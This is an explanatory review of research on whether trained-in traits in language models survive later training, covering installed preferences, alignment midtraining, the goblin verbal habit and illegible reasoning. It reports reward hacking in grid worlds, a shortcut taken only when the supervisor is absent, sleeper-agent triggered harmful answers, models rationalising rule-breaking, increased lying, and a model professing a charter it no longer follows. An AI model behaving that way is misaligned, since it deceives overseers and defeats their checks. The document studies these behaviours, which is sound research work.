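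Whether an error ends up above or below its original level is much less predictable. When the error was accepted everywhere, the ten runs at the standard learning rate ended with error levels between 2% and 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting level. At a learning rate three times higher, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At the two highest learning rates, even errors confined to a single prompt spread, and accuracy collapsed. More widely accepted errors persisted more at every learning rate at which training converged, but whether errors rose or fell overall depended on the rate.

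Whether a wrong answer survived also depended on where the model already gave it. If the model gave it mainly on prompts where the checker accepted it, few rollouts on other prompts discouraged it. If the model gave it on every prompt, rejections suppressed it unless the checker accepted it everywhere. A KL penalty weakened all these effects and preserved the original mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepted. For the single-prompt errors, a strong penalty kept mistakes that training would otherwise have removed, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

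Li and colleagues put the errors into the network through supervised training, and a shared error in that network is a single two-digit string. They haven't tested a large language model, but the calculation extends naturally to verbal habits. A habit that helps on many kinds of prompt can spread to prompts where it makes no difference, while one that helps on only a few kinds may disappear even from those.

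#### A preference that never appears in the text

In that experiment, the outputs displayed the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training can also shift a preference that the outputs never express. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or of numbers. A judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been either instructed to love a certain animal or fine-tuned to have that preference. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

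Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal. After 80 updates, Kim and Choi compared the two trained models' preferences on 40 questions about animals. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The judge's preference was very weakly connected with reward, accounting for 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect. When the researchers removed that part of the reward and left the rest, the shift disappeared.

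The judge seems to have favoured strings that shared letters with its animal's name, or numbers of a certain size. Making such strings more probable then shifted the model's animal preference through shared weights. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In most combinations, the models' sampled answers barely changed or the test detected no shift. The test also detected no shift when the judge came from the other model family.

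Arithmetic training might shift the cheese preference in the same way. Kim and Choi's results suggest that the effect would be weak over 80 updates, and that we couldn't tell its direction from the content of the answers.

### Behaviour that the policy never samples

An unhelpful habit can also persist because the policy never tries anything better. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small grid worlds described in text. In one world, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles on a circular track. The designers want it to complete laps, which would earn a reward of up to about 50. The models instead learned to step on and off a single arrow. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models both settled at a reward of about 22, and their scores for completing laps ended near zero.

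To test whether GRPO's uniform credit caused this, Çağatan and Zhao tried GiGPO, a variant that also compares different actions taken from the same position. It made no difference in the two worlds where they compared the methods. They attribute this to the models never having taken the better route, so there was nothing for finer credit to reward.

The explanation is more convincing for Island Navigation than for Absent Supervisor. In Island Navigation, reaching the goal earns more than walking into the water, but the smaller models mistook the water for the goal and learned to end the episode quickly. Finer credit couldn't help a model that didn't reach the goal. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut is forbidden, but the agent loses reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more than the permitted route, even for a model that has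 discovered both. The persistence of the shortcut is therefore little evidence about exploration.

Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the outcome for the permitted route but did not change it. A small entropy bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the outputs incoherent. Increasing model size helped in some cases. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model on Island Navigation found the goal and earned close to the maximum, but other runs did not.

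Finer-grained credit assignment helped the household agent that kept inspecting the fridge, because some rollouts wasted fewer steps than others and training could reinforce the better behaviour. The boat that shuttles over one arrow is more like the loan model that never gave nationality as its reason. In both cases, a policy gradient could strengthen the alternative behaviour only after the policy had produced it at least once.

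## Experiments on traits installed before unrelated training

The models that steered a boat back and forth over one arrow picked up that habit during the training run. When a habit arises this way, or comes with the starting model, researchers often can't tell how strong it was at first or what supported it. To avoid this problem, they can install a trait on purpose by training a model until it reliably shows the trait. They then train the model on something else and measure how much of the trait remains.

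What the result means depends on whether the later training opposes the trait, supports it, or is unrelated to it. The same training run can oppose one trait and be unrelated to another. For example, rewarding a model for cheating on programming tests opposes a rule against cheating but is unrelated to a preference for cheddar. It is much less surprising for a trait to persist through training that supports it, as when a developer teaches a model to be considerate and then rewards it for being harmless.

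### Two preferences in one model

Khursheed and colleagues installed the cheese preference in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as one of five rules. Another rule told the model to favour America. In this character training, the model first trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents about an assistant that follows the rules, then on about 5,100 example answers. Finally, it went through 60 GRPO updates in which a second language model scored its answers against the rules.

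To measure the cheese preference, the researchers paired each of the six favoured cheeses with each of the six others. For the America rule, they used 60 pairs of one American and one foreign company. They asked about each pair in both orders, with five wordings for each order, for a total of 360 questions about cheese and 600 about companies. An answer that picked neither option counted against the preference. By the end of character training, the models almost always picked the favoured cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did.

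The main experiments then rewarded the models for breaking one of their rules, but the appendices include controls without that reward. Eight control runs of 60 updates each used chat prompts, borderline requests and openly harmful requests, which the reward encouraged the models to refuse. Afterwards, the models still picked the favoured cheese 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but picked the American company 18.8% to 89.0% of the time.

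Two further runs of 50 updates trained models to fix ordinary software bugs. After this training, the model whose constitution simply assigned it the rules picked the American company 59.5% of the time, while the model whose constitution derived the rules from loyalty to America picked it 77.0% of the time.

The bug-fixing runs give cleaner evidence of erosion than the runs on benign prompts, because both bug-fixing runs started from fully trained models with a preference for American companies near 100%. Four of the eight runs on benign prompts started one stage earlier, after training on the example answers. A closely related model, trained without the rule against harm, picked the American company 69.2% of the time at that stage and 98.2% after the GRPO updates, so some of the low final figures may partly reflect a low start.

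Training on bug fixing also made both models slightly less honest. On MASK, a test that pressures a model to say things it believes to be false, the rate of lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other.

### Why cheese lasted better than America

The paper doesn't explain why the two preferences fared so differently. They may never have been equally strong, since two preferences can both score near 100% even if one would withstand much more later training than the other. In the earlier calculation, a circuit that added 4 points to cheddar's score made the model pick cheddar 98% of the time. If it added 8 points, the figure would be 99.97%, which a test of 360 questions could not distinguish from 100%. If later training then took 3.5 points off each, the 4-point preference would fall to 62% and the 8-point preference to 98.9%.

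The model trained without the harm rule fits this explanation. After training on the example answers, it picked the favoured cheese 97.8% of the time and the American company 69.2% of the time. If all the questions were equally easy, these figures would correspond to leads of about 3.8 and 0.8 points. Much of the America preference's final strength therefore came from the 60 GRPO updates, and a similar number of updates on something else might undo much of that gain.

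The later prompts may also have activated the two preferences to different degrees. Chat requests seldom mention cheese, but requests for advice about business, technology or shopping can easily involve countries and companies. If the America preference affected those answers, the reward could strengthen or weaken it.

One possible cause is the scoring instructions. The judge that scored answers against the constitution withholds reward from any answer that cites the model's rules or values as its basis, unless the user has asked for a reason. Character training also included questions that rewarded siding with America, but the control runs left those out. The four control runs that used this judge ended between 18.8% and 52.3%. The highest figure, 89.0%, came from a run that rewarded helpfulness instead.

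That can't be the whole explanation, because a model rarely has reason to mention countries while fixing bugs. In those runs, the erosion probably came from changes to shared weights, which perhaps altered how the model answers in general. A model that became more even-handed would score lower on the company questions without coming to prefer foreign firms, because declining to choose counts against the preference.

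The cheese rule may also be easier to retain because it consists of twelve names on two lists. In one published example, the model recalls in its reasoning which list each cheese is on and picks accordingly. To favour American companies, a model has to recognise where each company comes from and give that more weight than everything else it has learned about the two companies.

One version of the constitution presented the cheese preference as a consequence of loyalty to America. Models trained on that version still kept the cheese preference at 90% or more in runs where they picked the American company about half the time or less. The preference doesn't seem to have depended on the reason the models had learned to give for it.

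Whether the cheese preference survived also depended on chance. Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating, which opposed the rule against cheating but was unrelated to the cheese preference. Two of these runs started from the same model and used the same recipe, yet the model picked the favoured cheese on 359 of 360 questions after one run and only 46.4% of the time after the other. The preference survived most of the unrelated training, but a developer with a single run could not have been sure that it would.

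All these results come from one model with 20 billion parameters. At every stage, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and kept the original weights fixed. An adapter has far less capacity than the full network to keep unrelated skills separate, so training all the weights might cause more erosion or less.

### What remained after opposing training

When the reward directly opposed a rule, character training slowed the model's shift away from the rule but didn't prevent it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rephrased as mathematics problems. After 60 updates, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests in a separate test set, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 updates, the rates were closer, at 85% to 91% for the character-trained models and 92%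 for the original.

The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay. The model trained without it reached 58.7% after 60 updates, while the averages for the three constitutions that included it ranged from 55.0% to 64.3%. Something else about character training must have slowed the change.

The rule still affected the models' reasoning after it no longer determined what they did. By the end of training, the character-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Putting the constitution in the prompt reduced harmful answers in all 12 models tested, though most of the effect of the opposing training remained.

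Some behaviour also survived on kinds of task that the opposing reward did not cover. After training that rewarded cheating in multi-step coding tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks. Training on the disguised harmful requests made the original model lie more on MASK, but barely affected the character-trained models.

### Documents about AI, followed by reasoning training

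Developers can also try to shape a model before it becomes an assistant. In alignment midtraining, they continue pretraining it on documents about how AI systems should behave, hoping the influence will last through the reinforcement learning that follows. The evidence on whether it lasts seems contradictory at first.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test on a model similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose a well-behaved action, and another on the same number of documents in which they choose a harmful one. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The pipeline included no safety training, so the later training was about as unrelated to the documents' message as a realistic pipeline allows.

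After reasoning training, the copies still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. On most conversational tests, however, the copy that had read about good behaviour scored about the same as the one that had read about bad behaviour. The first copy behaved better on a test of blackmail but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests that required a series of actions, such as coding tasks the model could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

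OpenAI concludes that the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, but the same results can be read more favourably. The differences on multiple-choice questions persisted, and both midtrained copies scored at least as well as the copy without midtraining on every conversational test. The documents therefore seem to have had a lasting effect, though not the intended one. Reading about badly behaved AI helped about as much as reading about well-behaved AI, which suggests that the documents mainly made alignment more salient to the model.

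The copies could show no difference on the other tests even if reinforcement learning erased nothing. For example, the trait may never have spread from stories to coding tasks. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the copies on the same tasks before and throughout reasoning training. Most of OpenAI's conversational scores also rose in all the copies during reinforcement learning, and such a shared improvement can shrink a difference even if its source remains.

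By contrast, Khursheed and colleagues say that *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 report by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training on documents about a constitution had effects that persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The two results are compatible because harmlessness training probably supports much of the behavior a constitution prescribes, while OpenAI's reasoning training had no such aim.

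#### When the training data fit two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, assigning work by qualifications and fairness regardless of price. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, mixed with ordinary text.

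The researchers then gave each model general instruction training and 8,192 examples of the clerk's task. In every example, the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter, so the examples favoured neither motive. Both motives survived this training. When a later test made them conflict, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

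A small amount of opposing training weakened both motives. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second.

The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because they supplied the entire signal about which motive to follow. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so they did not directly favor either one. Similarly, a tiny length penalty can supply the entire signal once every answer is correct.

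In conversation, the model whose behaviour had reversed still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same kind of ambiguous task, this time using Gemma-4-26B. After supervised training, the model that had read charter documents led a control model that had not by 34% in charter-following. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the lead was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, the benefit of the documents declined only slightly over 256 updates.

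Training may have selected on a trait that only appears neutral. Finding the cheapest crew requires comparing a few prices, while applying the charter requires checking skill, specialties and recent work, then breaking ties in a fixed order. A model that can't write out its reasoning will probably make more mistakes with the charter, so rollouts that rely on price will earn more reward even though both methods give the same answer when applied correctly. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation. In the reasoning they examined, the model often cited the charter to narrow its options and then chose on price, and it wasn't clear whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

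Rules that later examples don't use may fade as well. In a second invented setting, models were trained on documents about a fictional version of the Python programming language. The later coding examples used four of its unusual rules and omitted four. Models of every size got better at the rules in the examples and worse at the omitted ones. This resembles the cheese preference during arithmetic training, except that the coding examples repeatedly showed correct programs without the omitted rules, which may have taught the models that the language doesn't use them.

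| Study | Model | Later training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning training, no safety training | Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Copies still differed as expected |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Same | Tests requiring a series of actions | No significant difference on average |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Alignment tests | Effects persisted |
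| Baines and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Examples that fit both motives | Choices where the motives conflict | 90% followed the charter |
| Baines and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Same, with 2% opposing examples | Same | 13% followed the charter |
| Baines and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B | GRPO on cases that fit both motives, without reasoning | Lead over a control model | 8%, compared with 34% after supervised examples |

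The studies seem to disagree mostly because they differ in what the later training rewards and how closely the test resembles the documents. Effects lasted when later training supported the trait or was neutral, and when the test closely resembled the documents. They were weak or absent when the test involved a different kind of behaviour, or when another motive earned more reward. This explanation is provisional because the models also differ in size and amount of training, and Baines and colleagues did only one run in most conditions.

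### Wash-out and the order of the data

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) showed in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that supervised training on harmless material can also erode a trait. They used two released versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer from a philosophy of impermanence. One had learned only from example answers, while the other had first trained on documents about the philosophy. Both misbehaved much less often than the original model in simulated scenarios that tempt an AI to act in its own interest.

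De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on answers that the original model had written to generic prompts. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. The measurements are also sensitive to how the models are tested. In another comparison from the same project, an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers tested them together.

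The later training data was unrelated to the philosophy, but it consisted of answers from the original model, which lacked the trait. Imitating those answers pulls the trained model back towards the original, and because the weights are shared, this can also affect its responses to prompts about the philosophy. On-policy reinforcement learning has no such pull unless a KL penalty adds one, because its rollouts come from the model that already has the trait. The loss of the trait under supervised training is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning on arithmetic would also remove it.

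The same training restored some of the model's scientific ability, which learning the philosophy had damaged. The philosophical answers came from Claude Opus, so Qwen had to learn an unfamiliar style of reasoning along with the trait. The style and the trait may have depended on some of the same weight changes, in which case undoing the damage would also have undone part of the trait.

De la Fuente and Conmy installed the trait with an adapter. The trait eroded more when they kept training that adapter than when they merged it into the model and then either trained a new adapter or updated all the weights. Training the same adapter confines every update to the few weights that hold the trait. The researchers describe these comparisons as suggestive, and most of the results come from single runs.

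#### Mixing old and new data

A trait can last much better if the data that supports it stays in the training mixture. De la Fuente and Conmy compared two schedules that used the same 9,963 philosophical examples and 2,956 generic answers written by Qwen. When they mixed all the data from the start, the model took the harmful action in 5.4% of scenarios testing whether it would let someone die, averaged over three runs. In a run that left the generic answers until after the philosophical training, the rate was about the same as the original model's, at 35% in one part of the paper and 48% in another.

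Scientific ability recovered under both schedules. The generic answers therefore didn't necessarily destroy the trait, but they did when nothing else in the mixture maintained it. The second schedule came from a separate line of experiments, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

A small calculation shows how much old data it might take to preserve a trait. Suppose each new arithmetic example lowers the log-odds of picking cheddar by 0.01 through shared weights (before multiplying by the learning rate). A fraction $f$ of the examples are old cheese questions, whose answers favour cheddar 98% of the time. If the model currently picks cheddar with probability $p$, an average old example raises the log-odds by $0.98-p$. The preference stops changing when

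$$f\,(0.98-p)=0.01\,(1-f)$$

| Share of old examples | Where the preference settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | Disappears |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 95% |

In this calculation, the critical share is just over 1%. With a smaller share, the old examples can't offset the steady loss even at full strength, and the preference eventually disappears. With a larger one, the preference settles at a level that holds however long training continues. The critical share would be lower if each arithmetic example did less damage, and zero if arithmetic did none.

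The old examples here are supervised, so their push gets stronger as the preference weakens. A reward for picking cheddar would instead lose its effect as cheddar became rare, so old data that relies on reward works best if developers include it before the trait has gone.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested a mixture of this kind at OpenAI. They devoted 5% of a reinforcement-learning run to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and the rest to standard training. They trained a baseline model on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing power. On separate conversations testing those traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the model trained on the mixture scored 0.607. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests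 of alignment and beneficial behaviour.

The effect extended to subjects the conversations didn't cover. In another run, the special 5% covered only health, but the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code. This suggests the data needn't include every situation where developers want a trait to appear.

The experiment does not show that the traits would last if the special data stopped. The paper's tests of persistence applied opposing pressure through adversarial prompts and training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model trained on the mixture resisted both better than a baseline, but Jagadeesh and colleagues say that isolating the sources of this advantage will take further work. Testing whether the traits wash out would require switching both models to ordinary mathematics and code and tracking their scores.

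### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

Some installed behaviours appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Later training without that trigger is the clearest case of training that leaves a circuit inactive.

How well this protects the behaviour depends on the part of the network that detects the trigger. As with the diamond shard's bids, updates change the behaviour in proportion to how active this detector is, so they do not change it directly if the detector stays off. This is true even if the model is not planning to protect a goal. Weight decay would barely weaken the behaviour in a typical reinforcement-learning run, but changes elsewhere in the network could still affect it.

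The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that a model could behave well throughout later safety training and still have an unwanted triggered behaviour afterwards. The result doesn't establish that installed behaviours generally persist. Researchers who study deliberately flawed models have since found some of them brittle, and now test whether an installed behaviour lasts through harmless training. De la Fuente and Conmy took their wash-out test from that work.

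Khursheed and colleagues provide more recent evidence on how well a network can keep triggered and untriggered cases apart. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests that came with a particular introduction, and penalised it for answering the same requests without one. By the end of a single run of 150 updates, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of test requests with the introduction and to fewer than 1% without it. The penalty on ordinary prompts therefore did not suppress the triggered behaviour. Because the reward was maintaining that behaviour, the run doesn't show how long it would have lasted otherwise.

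Midway through the run, the model also answered up to a third of the harmful requests that lacked the introduction, though this share later fell. Even at the end, similar introductions also triggered the behaviour, including a paraphrase that shared none of the trigger words. A detector this loose would sometimes respond to ordinary prompts, so training on varied material could affect the behaviour even if the exact trigger never appeared.

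The cheese preference is similarly triggered by the names of cheeses. Bug reports and arithmetic problems rarely contain anything close to those names, while a much broader set of cues triggers a preference for American companies. If that difference explains the results, a cheese preference should erode faster during training on recipes and restaurant reviews than during training on code, even if the reward didn't depend on which cheese the model recommended.

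## Observations of deployed language models

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, with a prompt instructing the model to be a playful and wise mentor. While training models to follow that prompt, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. The models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, even with users who had never chosen the personality. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

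OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates.

The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did. Still, a third of the mentions came from outside the personality.

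### From one personality to the whole model

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If each dataset had been equally likely to favour either kind of output, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creature words only about 1.3% of the time.

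Nerdy training therefore rewarded the habit. It is less clear whether the words themselves raised the reward, as OpenAI's summary implies, or only appeared in playful answers that would have scored just as well without them. Replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in the same answers and rescoring them would help to settle this, since the scores would stay the same if the word had no effect.

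Outside the Nerdy condition, that reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A single shared direction in the network would produce this pattern. Suppose training adds $\delta$ to the score of "goblin" on every prompt. A frequency of $p$ then becomes $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

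A rare word's frequency grows by a factor of about $e^\delta$, whatever it was before. If that factor is 3, a rate of 1% becomes 2.9% and a rate of 0.01% becomes 0.03%. A circuit that responded only to the Nerdy prompt would have left the rate without that prompt unchanged.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training. This is the most natural reading, but another reward common to both conditions could also have raised both rates. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also does not say how its other rewards scored creature words, so the habit may have slightly raised or lowered the reward for ordinary answers, or had no effect on it. A small penalty would have reduced the use of such a rare word only slowly.

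### How copying feeds a habit back

Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Supervised fine-tuning copies the habit whether or not anything still rewards it, because it makes every word of an example more likely, including "goblin" where the word added nothing to the answer. OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop, because the model becomes more likely to repeat the habit and its outputs can supply more examples.

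If a model trains on a random sample of its own answers to the same prompts, the expected update is zero, for the same reason that a choice with no effect on reward gets no update on average. Training on model outputs therefore amplifies a habit only if it appears more often in the training examples than in the answers the model would otherwise give.

Selecting which examples a model trains on can make a rare habit more common. Suppose a filter is 1.5 times as likely to keep an answer that mentions goblins as one that doesn't. If the model reproduces the filtered data faithfully, the habit becomes about 1.5 times as common with each round of filtering and training, and about 7.6 times as common after five rounds.

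Reusing answers from one setting as training examples for another can also make a word more common there. For example, if goblins appeared in 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of others, and 5% of the examples for ordinary conversation were Nerdy answers with the Nerdy prompt removed, goblins would appear in about 0.6% of those examples, six times the ordinary rate. OpenAI doesn't say how it selected the reused answers or whether it kept their original prompts.

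A language model's habit can pass to a later model through training data, even if the circuit that first produced it doesn't survive. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 from scratch, a new network learned to talk about goblins from text, and no earlier goblin circuit survived. If GPT-5.5 began with an older model's weights, it may have inherited the circuit as well. It isn't possible to tell which happened from how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins.

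### Whether the goblins faded

GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Examples in its fine-tuning data still supported the habit, and the old reward may have too, so the increase doesn't show that the habit persisted without support.

An earlier fall is no better evidence of erosion. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If the affected users then received answers like everyone else's, the figures above imply that total mentions would fall by about 66% even with no change to the model's weights.

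OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction. The instruction can make these mentions rare, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

Two changes could test persistence: the reward that favoured creatures was removed, and creature words were filtered out of the training data. It is unclear whether the habit then faded. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for the model that followed in July, does not mention creature words. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee saying that people weren't discussing "goblinbench" enough. The remark hints at an improvement, but it includes no figures and may have been a joke.

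A measured fall in goblin mentions could have more than one explanation. Supervised examples without goblins train the model against the habit wherever it would have used one, and a model trained from scratch on filtered data might never have learned the habit. OpenAI could run a cleaner test by further training a saved copy of GPT-5.5 on tasks where creature words don't affect the reward, and counting goblin mentions at intervals with the Codex instruction removed.

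### What outsiders could see

Users had noticed GPT models mentioning goblins and were guessing at the cause before OpenAI published its explanation. Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted the use of creature words in its own traffic and confirmed that it had changed across GPT models. Arena did not instruct the models to avoid mentioning creatures, so its plot is independent evidence that the habit existed.

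*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to elicit the habit of mentioning goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, with no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time and GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in only 2 of 50 answers across five models. The author took these results as evidence that the habit was not a side effect of training on human feedback, and leaned slightly towards the view that it was a state that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI's account later traced the habit to a training reward.

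These prompts measured a different trait, since a model can overuse goblins in metaphors without favouring them when someone asks for an animal. One reader whose instructions asked for a wry sense of humour did see goblins, which fits a habit tied to a playful style. The samples were also small. If 1% of answers to a prompt contain a goblin, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

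The goblin case shows that a habit rewarded in one narrow setting can spread through a commercial model and appear in its successor, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The November check included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of the words and asked for them to be added. If the words had faded during the next round of training, there would probably have been no investigation or article. Users would mostly hear about the habits that spread, even if 95 of every 100 disappeared.

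Outsiders also lack the information they would need to explain a change. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported another apparent change in August 2026, an increase in swearing. Its writer proposed a reason, but the increase could have come from training, new system instructions or a change in what users ask for. OpenAI doesn't disclose its full training data and rewards, and outsiders have no version of ChatGPT trained without the suspected cause to use as a comparison.

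### Reasoning that turns into gibberish

Researchers have also reported strange language in the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, on difficult science questions. All of the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegible passages, but returned to normal language for the final answer. DeepSeek's R1, for example, began a chemistry problem in fluent English and later produced strings such as "Mom likes y’all base abstracts".

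Jose attributed this to reinforcement learning, partly because DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, almost never wrote such text. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran Jose's code, changing only the company that hosted R1, and got different results. Both companies appear to have used the same 8-bit compression of the weights.

| | Jose's provider (Targon) | New provider (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
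| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the new provider, no reasoning scored above 5, and the author found none of it illegible in any meaningful sense. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, 48% of answers were incorrect, down from 78%. A commenter on the post had also struggled to reproduce the original result. The most likely explanation for R1's gibberish is a faulty server set-up, so the gibberish is weak evidence about what training left in the weights.

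Jose accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. This weakens the comparison with DeepSeek-V3, because a difference between R1 and V3 could also come from the server. Jose thought the results for Qwen models were less sensitive to the provider, but wasn't confident of this.

#### Leftover, useful or merely unpunished

Server problems do not explain all odd reasoning. The write-up of the re-run describes OpenAI's o3 as a separate case, whose reasoning starts out strange but readable and then becomes much harder to follow. Jose quotes an o3 passage containing the phrase "disclaim disclaim watchers". The phrase looks meaningless, but o3 had elsewhere used "watchers" to mean the people overseeing it.

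Such text could be vestigial, like the reasoning in the loan experiment. Jose suggests instead that the words may mean nothing, but that each one gives the network another pass in which to compute. In that case, the words still help the model earn reward, so training would tend to preserve them.

The text might also contain useful information in a compressed or private form. Jose thought this unlikely, because reasoning in a more efficient private language should produce better answers than ordinary reasoning.

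A third possibility is that the language of the reasoning drifts, which can happen when training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize strange wording. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests a mix of drift and usefulness, in which models might come to use gibberish incidentally unless developers act against it. One experiment could then find that the gibberish does nothing, and another that removing it hurts performance.

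In one of two tests on QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, Jose cut off the reasoning where it started to become illegible and forced the model to answer. Incorrect answers increased by 36%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible text was useful. However, the cut removed all the later reasoning, legible or not. Removing the same amount of readable reasoning at the same point might have increased errors just as much.

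The other test sampled 100 responses per question and compared their legibility with their correctness. The average correlation was only 0.061. Comparing responses to the same question prevents hard questions from distorting the result, and GRPO calculates advantages from the same comparison. By this measure, illegibility was nearly unrelated to reward in the finished model, though it may have affected reward earlier in training, when it was developing.

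Researchers could separate the explanations better by editing the strange passages and letting the model continue from there:

| If the passage is | Deleting it | Replacing it with meaningless filler of equal length | Rewriting it in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useless leftover | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Extra time to compute | Accuracy falls | Little loss | Little loss |
| Ordinary reasoning in odd words | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little loss |
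| Reasoning in a private code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls if the rewriting misses the content |

Small losses in accuracy after the edits would be ambiguous, because unfamiliar text alone can reduce a model's accuracy. The edits would also show only what the passages do now. To learn whether drift or selection made the passages common, researchers would need copies of the model saved throughout training and, ideally, several runs with different random seeds. Penalizing illegible text in some of those runs would test whether readable reasoning lowers accuracy.

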